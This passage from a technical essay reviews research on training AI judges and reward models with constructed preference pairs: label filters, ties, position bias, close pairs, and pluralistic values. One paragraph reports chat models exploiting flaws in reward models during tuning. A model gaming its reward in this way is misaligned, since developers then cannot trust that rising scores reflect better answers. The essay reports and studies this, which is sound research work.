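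Model judges also disagreed about these requests. Krishnan and colleagues compared responses guided by the principles with responses from the preference-tuned model. With what appear to be the same settings, a Gemma judge preferred the guided responses 29% of the time and a GLM judge 58%. On the code with transplanted bugs, the same two judges gave 67% and 70%. A developer using one model to check labels would therefore get similar labels for code with either model, but quite different ones for general helpfulness.

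### A filter that keeps guesses

The Self-Taught Evaluator's filter could make this worse, since it keeps a pair if any of fifteen sampled judgments matches the label. If a single judgment matches with probability p, the filter keeps the pair with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵.

| Chance that one judgment matches the label (p) | Chance that the pair survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.997% |
| 0.1 | 79% |
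| 0.05 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 14% |
| 0.001 | 1.5% |

A judge that guesses which of two letters is more helpful still keeps practically every pair, because about half its judgments will match the label. One of these matching judgments, chosen at random, goes into the training set with the reason the judge gave. The next judge may therefore learn to say that the letter is clearer or better organised, when the real difference was the point about the lease.

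Pairs with wrong labels get through nearly as easily. If the judge correctly picks the response labelled "worse" nine times out of ten, the pair still has a 79% chance of being kept, along with one of the judge's mistaken judgments.

The pairs the filter removes are often the most useful for training the judge. Suppose a judge almost always marks down responses that begin with a question, and prefers them only 1% of the time. A developer builds 1,000 pairs, and in 100 of them the better response rightly begins with a question. The judge gets the other 900 right 95% of the time, so they all survive the filter. Only about 14 of the 100 pairs that could correct its habit survive, so their share of the training set falls from 10% to 1.5%.

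A reward model trained on the same pairs wouldn't have this problem. The Bradley–Terry update is proportional to one minus the probability the model assigns to the label, so a pair whose label it gives a 1% probability counts about twenty times as much as one whose label it gives 95%. The disadvantage is that wrong labels count heavily too. J1's reinforcement learning is closer to the filter in this respect, because training can strengthen a correct verdict only if the judge sometimes produces one.

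Repeated rounds of training could weaken even a firm habit. If the 14 surviving pairs raise the judge's rate of correct verdicts from 1% to 5%, more than half of the 100 will survive the next round. Wang and colleagues similarly expected the training set to grow as the judge improves and finds more correct judgments. They also took the first round's judgments from Mixtral, which may not share the seed model's habits. But the 14 pairs have to outweigh 900 others that don't discourage the habit, and if none survive, this improvement can't start.

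The finished judge seems to have made many of its mistakes consistently. When Wang and colleagues sampled 32 judgments per test pair and took the majority verdict, its RewardBench score rose only from 88.3 to 88.7, and its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose only from 78.9 to 79.5. If most of its errors had come from random variation on pairs it usually judged correctly, voting would have removed more of them.

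A stricter filter would remove most of the invented reasons, but it wouldn't solve the problem because it would also remove nearly everything the judge didn't already know. If at least 12 of the 15 judgments had to match, a judge that was guessing would keep only about 2% of pairs, while a judge that was right 90% of the time would keep 94%.

### Help that shows only in the outcome

Sometimes even the person being helped can't tell which response is better. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) describes a model that writes mnemonics for difficult English words, such as linking "benevolent" to "benefit". 45 students used the mnemonics in a flashcard app over three months. They rated mnemonics from 1 to 5 and chose between pairs, while the app recorded how many attempts they needed to learn each word.

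The students' opinions barely predicted which mnemonic helped them learn. The higher-rated mnemonic led to faster learning in 51% of 73 pairs, and the mnemonic students chose did so in 41% of 59. Neither figure is distinguishable from chance. Across individual students, the correlation between a rating and the number of attempts was only −0.06. Noise may partly explain these results, since each pair had fewer than four labels on average and one student's attempts at one word are a rough measure of learning. The test also covered only short-term recall. Still, ratings and choices agreed in 68% of pairs, so the students' preferences weren't random.

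Human labels would not have fixed this, because a judge trained on the students' choices would have learned what they liked rather than what helped them remember. A constructed pair could teach a judge to reject a mnemonic with the wrong definition, but a developer has to measure which of two correct mnemonics is easier to remember. The generator also limits what a judge can learn from constructed pairs. In the same study, two experts compared mnemonics from the trained model, GPT-4 and a freelance writer, and found that the writer used much simpler keywords and images that were easier to picture. Pairs built from those two models, which were current in 2024, would have contained little of either.

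Recorded outcomes can label pairs with little extra work. AI Research Brief's *700K Paper Pairs Distill Taste, Null Spaces Expose Blind Spots* (2026) describes a judge that outperformed GPT-5.2 after training on 700,000 pairs of research papers, with citations as the signal of quality. No one had to compare the papers for this purpose, because the labels came from how other researchers had responded to the work rather than from how the pairs were produced. But citations are an imperfect measure of quality. *TastyBench* (2025) found that leading models of the time were bad at predicting which papers would gather citations fastest, and it suggests that citation speed may be a flawed measure of good research.

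### What experts prefer

Expert judgement can stand in for an outcome that is years away. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test doesn't cover. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

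The researchers' initial preferences matched those of colleagues outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time. After the discussions, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points, and capped how often one proposal could appear. They estimate that an expert would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. Based on the schedule they describe, scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the test.

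The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of the pairs. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none was distinguishable from guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten points either way. The real margin is wider because the pairs reuse 50 proposals, so an unusual opinion about one proposal can affect up to ten pairs. The experts' 77% has a margin of about nine points. Models probably trail the experts, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and the comparison somewhat favours the experts because they had discussed the proposals while each model judged alone.

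Opus 4.6 wrote both proposals in every pair, yet it did no better than chance at picking out the ones that experts rated at least two points higher. A developer could easily have used it to build thousands of such pairs, but would have had no way to label them.

The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models did so anyway. When both proposals answered the same question, the fit to that question seemed to drive 42% of the models' predictions, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. Training with modified prompts rewards attention to this fit, because the better response in every pair is the one that answers the prompt as written. Such training might therefore make a judge worse at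 choosing between two proposals that both address the question, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The researchers' discussions show what a label for such pairs would have to contain. Baig and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement, and 23% came from a researcher misreading a proposal or from confusing text, while 9% came from not knowing about earlier work. More care or reading could fix these problems. But another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Future experiments might settle disagreements over facts, but not over what matters most.

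Peer review offers a larger supply of expert opinion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. This avoids spending an hour on each pair, but the reviewers scored finished papers, so some of what they knew would not be in the proposals.

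Soundness may also be the easier half of the task. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Methods textbooks explain how to design a study, so a developer could deliberately damage a good design and be fairly sure that the label is correct. It is much less clear how to make a question slightly less worth asking.

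### Learning beyond the examples

A developer might answer that these problems can be overcome, because models can learn more than their examples contain. Geng and colleagues' chat model improved when trained on answers weaker than its own, and the Self-Taught Evaluator got better at safety from pairs that weren't about safety. A judge also only has to recognise good help, just as people can recognise a good joke they could never have written. Its seed model was trained on a lot of expert writing, so further training on obvious faults might be enough to teach the judge to apply that knowledge.

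Some evidence supports this. Krishnan and colleagues' judge picked the higher-rated therapy response 92% of the time with no special training. Those pairs may have been easy to tell apart, though, since the preferred responses satisfied 3.1 of the written principles on average and the others 0.8. Fable 5's score on TASTE rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. It may therefore be able to judge proposals better than its quick verdicts suggest, and training a judge to reason more carefully could help. Hall and Myers also cite analyses in which models' ability to direct their own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. But an experiment's results soon show whether it was a good choice, while feedback on the booking-system recommendation takes two years.

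However, extra reasoning did not consistently help most models on TASTE. Showing them examples of the researchers' preferences helped some and not others, and the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. If real expert preferences can teach a model such shortcuts, pairs labelled by a rule are unlikely to do better. Extrapolation also needs a difference to start from. Pairs provide one if the stronger model spots a hidden problem slightly more often, but if neither model ever does, the difference has to come from the seed.

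Even where extrapolation works, it may go too far. Geng and colleagues' pairs favoured three headings over two, and their chat model then produced 81. A judge that learns from the tenant's letter that one unrequested point is better than none could give its highest score to a letter with ten. It would also score the list of nine egg substitutes above the one substitute that works.

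## Choosing between two good answers

Developers often use a judge to pick the best of several answers from one strong model, and often all of them are decent. Constructed pairs give a judge little practice at choosing between good answers, because a developer can trust an unchecked label only when one response is clearly worse. The evidence on close choices is indirect because it comes from reward models, general chat models acting as judges, and chat models tuned on pairs, not from judges trained only on constructed pairs.

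### Why one response is usually much worse

A generator's responses vary in quality even when nobody tries to make them differ. One draft of a cover letter opens well, and the next draft from the same generator rambles. A developer who labels pairs without reading them needs the difference deliberately built into each pair to be larger than this variation.

Suppose quality varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the response labeled worse comes from a process, such as a smaller model, whose average is lower by d. The label is then right with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. The last column of the table shows roughly how many such pairs carry as much information as 100 correctly labeled pairs, if the labeling errors are random.

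| Drop in average quality (d) | Labels that are right | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 107 |
| 2 | 92% | 141 |
| 1 | 76% | 370 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 1,300 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 7,900 |

A developer who wants 90% of labels to be correct needs a drop of about 1.8, which leaves few pairs whose answers are nearly equal in quality. Smaller drops produce more of the close pairs needed to train a judge, but the labels on those pairs are little better than guesses.

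Editing a single response removes some of this variation because both versions share an opening and structure. But even a small edit can improve the response by accident.

Deliberate errors also tend to be easy to spot. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench in which a model must usually pick the one good response out of four. Its questions on factual accuracy draw on ordinary answers and answers from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. Reward models scored lowest when all the wrong answers contained natural mistakes. The researchers kept a question only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on which answer was accurate, which removed about 30% of the questions.

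In another part of the benchmark, called Focus, the wrong responses come from the modified-prompt method. The reward model with the best overall score got 98.4% of these questions right, compared with 84.6% on factual accuracy and 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". The comparison is loose, because the three parts test different skills and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 80.5% on Focus. Still, a reward model that already gets nearly all the Focus questions right has little more to learn from pairs like these.

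A developer could have a strong model check the labels on closer pairs, but that model also becomes less accurate as the answers get closer in quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 agreed with the dataset's reference scores 94.1% of the time when the gap in quality was large and 66.3% of the time when it was small.

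### When a judge has to name a winner

Some pairs are ties, meaning neither response is better. The Bradley–Terry model can represent a tie as two equal scores. If the votes on a training pair are split evenly, the training loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so training pulls them together. A constructed pair always has a winner, so it only pushes scores apart. The Self-Taught Evaluator's test on MT-Bench also left out ties.

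A judge with no good reason to prefer either response often chooses by position. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) showed twelve judges each pair in both orders. The judges picked whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) collected four votes on each pair, again swapping the order. At the least random setting, a Qwen judge's votes split evenly on 929 pairs, and on 905 of these it had voted for whichever response came first every time.

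A developer who asks the judge to compare two responses in both orders can treat a changed verdict as a sign of a tie. J1's training may make that sign less reliable, because it usually rewarded only verdicts that were right in both orders. If the consistency carries over to tied pairs, the judge will favour the same response in both orders for no good reason, and the developer will think the verdict is firm. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

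Arbitrary preferences do more harm when the scores train another model. In the standard setup, tuning multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is its score and 1/β sets how strongly tuning favours high scores. If two equally good answers start out equally likely and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher, that answer becomes 1.6 times as likely as the other when 1/β = 5. When 1/β = 50, it becomes 148 times as likely, so the other good answer almost disappears.

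*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that many popular reward models score equally good responses differently, and that this can lead to worse chat models. The proposed fix is to score each response repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), then give responses the same reward when their scores fall into one cluster. Chat models trained on these rewards exploited flaws in the reward model less and gave better answers.

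A judge can also call too many ties. Landesberg found that when GPT-5 scored answers separately from 0 to 100, it used about 20 different scores and tied 67% of pairs. Picking its top-scored answer out of four, with ties broken at random, achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick.

Direct comparison recovered much of the lost information. On the 7,000 pairs, choosing by separate scores achieved 21% of the possible improvement, while choosing by direct comparison achieved 61%. Some of these pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflates both figures. GPT-5's separate scores were tied in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed, and direct comparison picked the right answer in 78.5% of them. Landesberg warns that the benefit was less consistent in stricter tests with four answers.

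Forcing a judge to choose can therefore reveal preferences that don't show in its scores. But GPT-5 could answer "tie" in these comparisons and did so only 3.9% of the time. Landesberg's figures imply that about 520 of the pairs GPT-5 scored equally also had equal reference scores, and that GPT-5 named a winner in at least 60% of those 520.

### Ties in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues test for this problem directly in the Ties part of RewardBench 2, which has 102 prompts with several correct answers each, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green.

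The score combines two requirements. All the correct answers must score higher than all the incorrect ones, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.1, violet 3.2 and brown 2.9, and only brown is incorrect. The model meets the first requirement because brown scores lowest, but it fails the second because red and violet are 1.8 points apart while violet is only 0.3 above brown. A chat model tuned on these scores would be rewarded more for switching from violet to red than for switching from brown to violet.

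Results on Ties vary widely among models that do well on the benchmark as a whole. The reward model with the best overall score got 81.2, and two judges from Contextual AI got just over 90. Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.2. Ties has only 102 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

How well a reward model handles ties depends heavily on its seed model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data from two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The one built on the raw pretrained model scored 54.1 on Ties, and the one built on the chat-tuned version scored 76.4. The score also depends on the training data. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 with one set of preference data, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both. These sets contained ordinary preference pairs and, as far as the paper describes them, no deliberate ties, so a reward model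 can learn to handle ties from pairs that all have winners. It is unknown whether constructed pairs are varied enough to teach this.

The test requires a score for each answer, so a judge that only names winners can't take it as designed. Malik and colleagues had judges rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the judges often gave several answers the same rating. Equal ratings help when several answers are equally good, as when a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, but hurt when one answer is slightly better. Some researchers skip the test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which develops written criteria for judges, used the other 1,763 cases and left out the Ties prompts because they didn't fit its setup.

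The rainbow question is also the easiest kind of tie, because each answer is short and clearly right or wrong. Two good cover letters differ in dozens of ways, and a high score on Ties doesn't show that a judge can decide whether those differences balance out.

### Errors among the best answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that once a developer tunes a chat model hard enough, mistakes in choosing between good answers do the most harm, even though the user gets a good answer either way.

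Their theorem compares an answer's true quality, r\*, with its score from a reward model or judge, r. It makes three main assumptions:

- For every prompt, the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In effect, this measures quality by rank, so an answer at 0.9 is better than 90% of what the starting model would write.
- The score depends only on true quality, r = f(r\*), and the scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The judge may put answers in the wrong order, but it can't bunch them together.
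- Tuning reaches its exact optimum, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

The first part of the theorem says that the tuned model's distance from the starting model depends only on β, not on the judge's mistakes. The second part gives the average true quality of its answers:

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer that the judge scores u. The factor e^(u/β) grows quickly with the score, so the average depends mostly on the answers the judge scores highest.

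Suppose a judge orders the bottom 90% of answers correctly but reverses the top 10%. The best answer gets a score of 0.9, and an answer that is really at 0.9 gets 1, so f⁻¹(u) = 1.9 − u for scores u above 0.9. The table compares this judge with one that makes no mistakes and one that reverses the bottom 10% instead.

| Strength of tuning (1/β) | No mistakes | Bottom tenth reversed | Top tenth reversed |
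|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8068 | 0.8067 | 0.8035 |
| 27 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.925 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.919 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.902 |

Picking the best of four random answers gives an average quality of 0.80, and picking the best of fifty gives 0.98. Light tuning, at 1/β = 5, is therefore about as selective as choosing from four answers, and reversing the top tenth barely lowers quality. At 1/β = 50, that reversal lowers quality from 0.98 to 0.92. Reversing the bottom tenth never changes quality much, because the tuned model almost stops writing those answers.

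With the top tenth reversed, true quality peaks at about 0.925 and then slowly falls toward 0.9 as tuning gets stronger. The judge's average score rises throughout and matches the "no mistakes" column, so a developer who watches only that score will see steady improvement.

Complete reversal is an extreme case. A judge trained on constructed pairs is more likely to order the best answers roughly at random. The theorem does not cover random order, since equally good answers could then get different scores, but a similar calculation shows that it lowers quality half as much as reversal does. At 1/β = 50, quality would be about 0.95.

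Zhang and colleagues also calculate from the theorem that a judge can come close to the best possible result with moderately strong tuning even if it ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly and misorders the rest. But a judge trained on constructed pairs mostly learns to tell good answers from bad ones, which helps more at the start of tuning than at the end.

How much the loss matters depends on how much the best answers differ, because a fall from 0.98 to 0.92 is a fall in rank. Nobody will notice the loss if the model's top tenth consists of nearly identical recipes for scrambled eggs, but it is serious if the top tenth consists of diagnoses and only the best few mention a dangerous possibility. The second assumption also excludes the fault that *Discretizing Reward Models* describes, because a judge whose scores depend only on true quality can't favour one of two equally good answers.

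### Rubrics refined on good and great answers

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether comparing better answers produces better rewards. For each of 5,000 prompts, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria. It then read two strong answers to the prompt and added or revised criteria to reflect what distinguished them. In one example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had the same score until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the response should call for urgent imaging, which only one did.

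The researchers took "good" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the most diverse condition, they used 16 answers per prompt from a wider set of strong models and compared the two top-scoring answers in each of several rounds. They then tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, to satisfy the rubrics. The win rates in the table are against Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model of the same size. The last column shows how often the rubrics scored GPT-4.1's preferred answer higher when both answers came from Qwen3-8B.

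| How GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement on stronger answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

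The general figures have a margin of error of about three points, so the increase from 33.5% to 36.8% could partly be chance. But the order is the same in every column of win rates. In the health and finance tests, models tuned on the unrefined rubrics also got worse sooner during long training runs, as the theorem predicts for rewards that fail among the best answers.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and decided which model won, and no people graded the answers. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both tasks so that the rubrics and the grader would not reflect different preferences. The win rates therefore show that the refined rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences better, not that people would like the answers more. Scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria from medical experts, provide more independent support. They rose from 0.291 with one good pair to 0.316 with one great pair and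 0.351 with four diverse ones.

Some of the benefit may come just from training on strong answers. A model trained only to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers won 35.9% of the general comparisons, more than the model tuned on rubrics from one good pair. But on finance, imitation won only 26.0%.

Even the best rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the stronger pairs, compared with about 70% of pairs from the weaker base model. The researchers counted ties as wrong, so the figure may be below 50% because many pairs of good answers satisfied the same criteria. It doesn't show that the rubrics were worse than guessing. Comparing great answers also rarely led to changes concerning tone or the quality of communication, which made up only 0.5% of the changes to the rubrics in the health tests.

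None of these pairs needed a label. GPT-4.1 determined which differences mattered, so the method relied on GPT-4.1's judgments of quality instead of the assumption behind a constructed pair. Simply adding 5,000 answers from stronger models to an ordinary reward model's training data did not make the reward model better at guiding the tuned model.

### Writing with no obvious errors

Creative writing is a good way to test whether judges that can recognise a bad answer can also choose between two acceptable ones. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, WritingPreferenceBench. The researchers, several of them at ByteDance, collected 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, ranging from poems and film scripts to product reviews.

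Twenty models wrote the texts. An automatic screen removed about 15% for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

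Four reward models that output only a number agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen general chat models, used as judges without special training, averaged 53.9%. The other three reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and one reached 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues use that figure to argue that judging creative writing requires explicit reasoning.

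The evidence for this is weak. The other two reasoning reward models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, while the best general chat model, Doubao 1.5 Pro, scored 68.7% without a reasoning mode. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1%. None of the three reasoning reward models learned only from constructed pairs, so even the score of 81.8% doesn't show what a model can learn from such pairs.

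The results for the score-only models also appear to contain an error. The English figures for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are identical in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two models of different sizes from different developers wouldn't produce that by chance, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Leaving out both rows raises the average from 52.7% to 54.7%, which hardly changes the conclusion. AceMath is also a reward model for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poetry well.

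Some models were not guessing, even though the average was near 50%. One reward model got 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs right, and o3 got only 42.0% of 600 Chinese pairs right. Both results are too far from 50% to be luck. In Chinese, o3 must have consistently favored something that the annotators disliked. A judge trained on constructed pairs could inherit such a preference from its seed model.

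The pairs are less evenly matched than one would expect from the screening. In English, the preferred texts averaged 2.9 and the others 1.6, which is roughly the difference between a publishable piece and a predictable or formulaic one. The preferred texts were also longer, averaging 1,450 words against 840, although the medians were closer (962 and 792). The benchmark therefore shows that, when neither text contained an obvious error, many models struggled with a gap that trained readers considered clear. It doesn't test ties or very close choices.

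The labels also have limits, because requiring two of three annotators to agree excludes little except pairs with equal scores. When each annotator prefers one of the two texts, at least two must prefer the same one. Some of the disagreement between models and annotators may reflect differences in readers' tastes. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Training on close pairs

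Two papers from 2026 argue that developers should keep pairs whose responses differ only slightly in quality. Both papers tuned chat models and used model graders to measure the results, so their findings apply to judges only by analogy.

In *From Individual to Common*, Yin and Shi (2026) had GPT-4o answer each of 10,000 open-ended prompts twice to create a dataset called Donkey. On a ten-point scale, the answers averaged 9.33, and the two answers to a prompt differed by 1.2 points. The gap was about 5.5 points on the same scale in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of pairs with model-written ratings.

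The way the researchers made the Donkey pairs doesn't indicate which answer is better, so they used reward models to label them. Two leading reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, agreed on only 63% of the pairs, compared with 80 to 90% on datasets with larger gaps between the two answers. The table shows how a small chat model, Gemma 2 2B, performed after tuning on different versions of the labels. Both benchmarks measure how often its answers beat those of a GPT-4 model.

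| Labels | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 0 | 37.7% | 47.5% |
| Random | 10,000 | 43.0% | 49.7% |
| Skywork-Reward | 10,000 | 48.2% | 64.6% |
| ArmoRM | 10,000 | 49.3% | 60.0% |
| Only pairs on which both agree | About 6,000 | 52.2% | 59.5% |
| Both where they agree, random elsewhere | 10,000 | 51.2% | 58.0% |
| Only pairs on which both agree, reversed | About 6,000 | 36.6% | 36.6% |

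Close pairs contain useful information, because reversing the agreed labels made the model much worse. But some of the improvement did not come from the labels. Even random labels raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by about five points, presumably because the model still learned from GPT-4o's writing.

The pairs on which the two reward models disagreed added little. Averaged over both benchmarks, the model tuned with random labels on those pairs scored 54.6, the same as the model tuned with ArmoRM's labels throughout. With Skywork-Reward's labels, the average was 56.4. Yin and Shi attribute these disagreements to individual preference, not mistakes. Either way, a developer who wants reliable labels would have to discard more than a third of the pairs, probably including many of the closest ones.

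They also tried a version of weak-model sampling by pairing GPT-4o's answers with those of Llama 3.2 1B. The model tuned on these pairs did as well on AlpacaEval 2 as the one tuned on close pairs (52.4% against 52.2%) but worse on a set of mathematics problems (16.8% against 21.4%, compared with 19.6% before tuning). The close pairs therefore had no advantage over the obvious ones for ordinary chat, but they avoided damaging other abilities. That benefit matters less for a judge that never has to solve the problems itself.

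*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that close pairs can make preference training worse. They split UltraFeedback's pairs into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings and used DPO to tune a chat model on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the difference, the worse the tuned model did. This seems to conflict with the Donkey results, but a close pair in UltraFeedback can consist of two mediocre answers, while both answers in a Donkey pair are usually strong.

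They use DPO on pairs with clear differences, then fine-tune the model to imitate the preferred response from each of the 7,387 closest pairs. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method also worked only for the closest pairs. When the researchers treated about half the dataset as close, the AlpacaEval 2 score dropped to 3.8%, almost exactly the model's starting score.

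When two good responses are nearly equal, a model trained by imitation can learn from either, so it hardly matters if the label is wrong. A judge can't benefit in the same way, because it has to learn which response is better and why. Donkey's pairs would suit a judge better, but its labels for close pairs would come from reward models that disagree with each other on 37% of them.

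## Preferences that differ between people

Some close choices have no correct answer because people want different things. For example, if two people tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, one might want a reply that draws on their faith and the other might want a secular one.

Constructed pairs can miss such preferences for two reasons. The generator may write two secular replies, so the pair doesn't contain the difference people care about. Or the pair may contain both kinds of reply, but its single label can't record that people disagree. The evidence on both problems is indirect and comes from surveys, chat models tuned on pairs, reward models trained on human votes, and general chat models acting as judges.

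### Replies that models rarely write

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared the replies people prefer with those models write. They chose 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and three short replies to each that reflected different values. For 70% of the prompts, the replies differed on one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and authority, to secular-rational ones, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and a say in decisions.

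The survey covered 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 prompts, each person picked a favourite from the three replies and an ordinary one written by Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then averaged each person's choices on the two dimensions. In every country the averages centred on the balanced replies but spread widely in all directions, and people differed much more within countries than between them.

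Twenty-one models answered the same prompts. In English, nearly all of the models gave answers that were, on average, secular-rational and self-expressive. Their scores matched the preference scores of only 41% of people, counting as a match anyone who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension.

The figure leaves out every choice of Llama's ordinary reply, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India, so it doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked the models' answers. The researchers excluded these choices because the ordinary reply usually leaned the same way as one of the other three, which gave that side two options. When they included them, people's scores shifted toward self-expression, but many people in each country still leaned toward survival values, and the split between traditional and secular preferences stayed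 balanced.

The models' uniformity limits what a set of pairs can contain. The researchers sampled four answers to a prompt from one model, and report that 60 to 80% of these sets of four had no answer expressing traditional or survival values. Averaged over the models, 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% a survival one. At that rate, at most about 8% of pairs drawn from one model would contain one traditional and one non-traditional answer. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably make the values more varied.

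Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They use a single prompt to ask one model for four responses "that represent diverse values", so it can make each response differ from those it has already written. When GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four separate times, every reply began "Of course!" and nearly all asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one suggested talking through the task, another suggested starting it for just five minutes, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity.

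Across the survey prompts, this raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. The instruction didn't name either value, so the models could evidently write such answers all along.

The researchers also tested whether the wider sets helped a model learn a preference. They had a GPT-4o judge label the answers by one chosen value, tuned chat models on the labels, and used the same judge to compare each tuned model with the original. The table shows win rates for Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning and DPO. A win rate of 50% means no change.

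| Value the labels favoured | One model, separate samples | 21 models, separate samples | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

The results in the first two columns were poor because the candidate responses were too alike. Wrong labels can't explain them, since the same judge set the labels and graded the outcome. Even secular-rational values, which the models already favoured, were hard to teach without traditional answers to compare them with. Using 21 models helped much less than changing the instruction. This counts against weak-model sampling, which also relies on different models to produce different responses.

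Negatively correlated sampling makes the candidate replies more varied but doesn't label which are better. To build the public dataset Community Alignment, the researchers still had 3,603 people make 233,319 comparisons and told them to follow their own opinions. A developer of constructed pairs could use the same sampling method to get a religious reply and a secular one to the grieving user, but how the two were made wouldn't show which is better.

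### A 60/40 split

Suppose a pair does contain the difference, and 60% of readers prefer a short reply, A, to a long one, B. The Bradley–Terry model fits their votes best when the score gap g satisfies σ(g) = 0.6, so g = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. If a developer constructs the same pair and labels A as better, the model is trained as if all readers preferred A. The training loss is then −ln σ(g), which keeps falling as g grows, so training pushes the gap up without limit.

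| Score gap | Predicted share preferring A | Loss on the constructed label | Average loss on the real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
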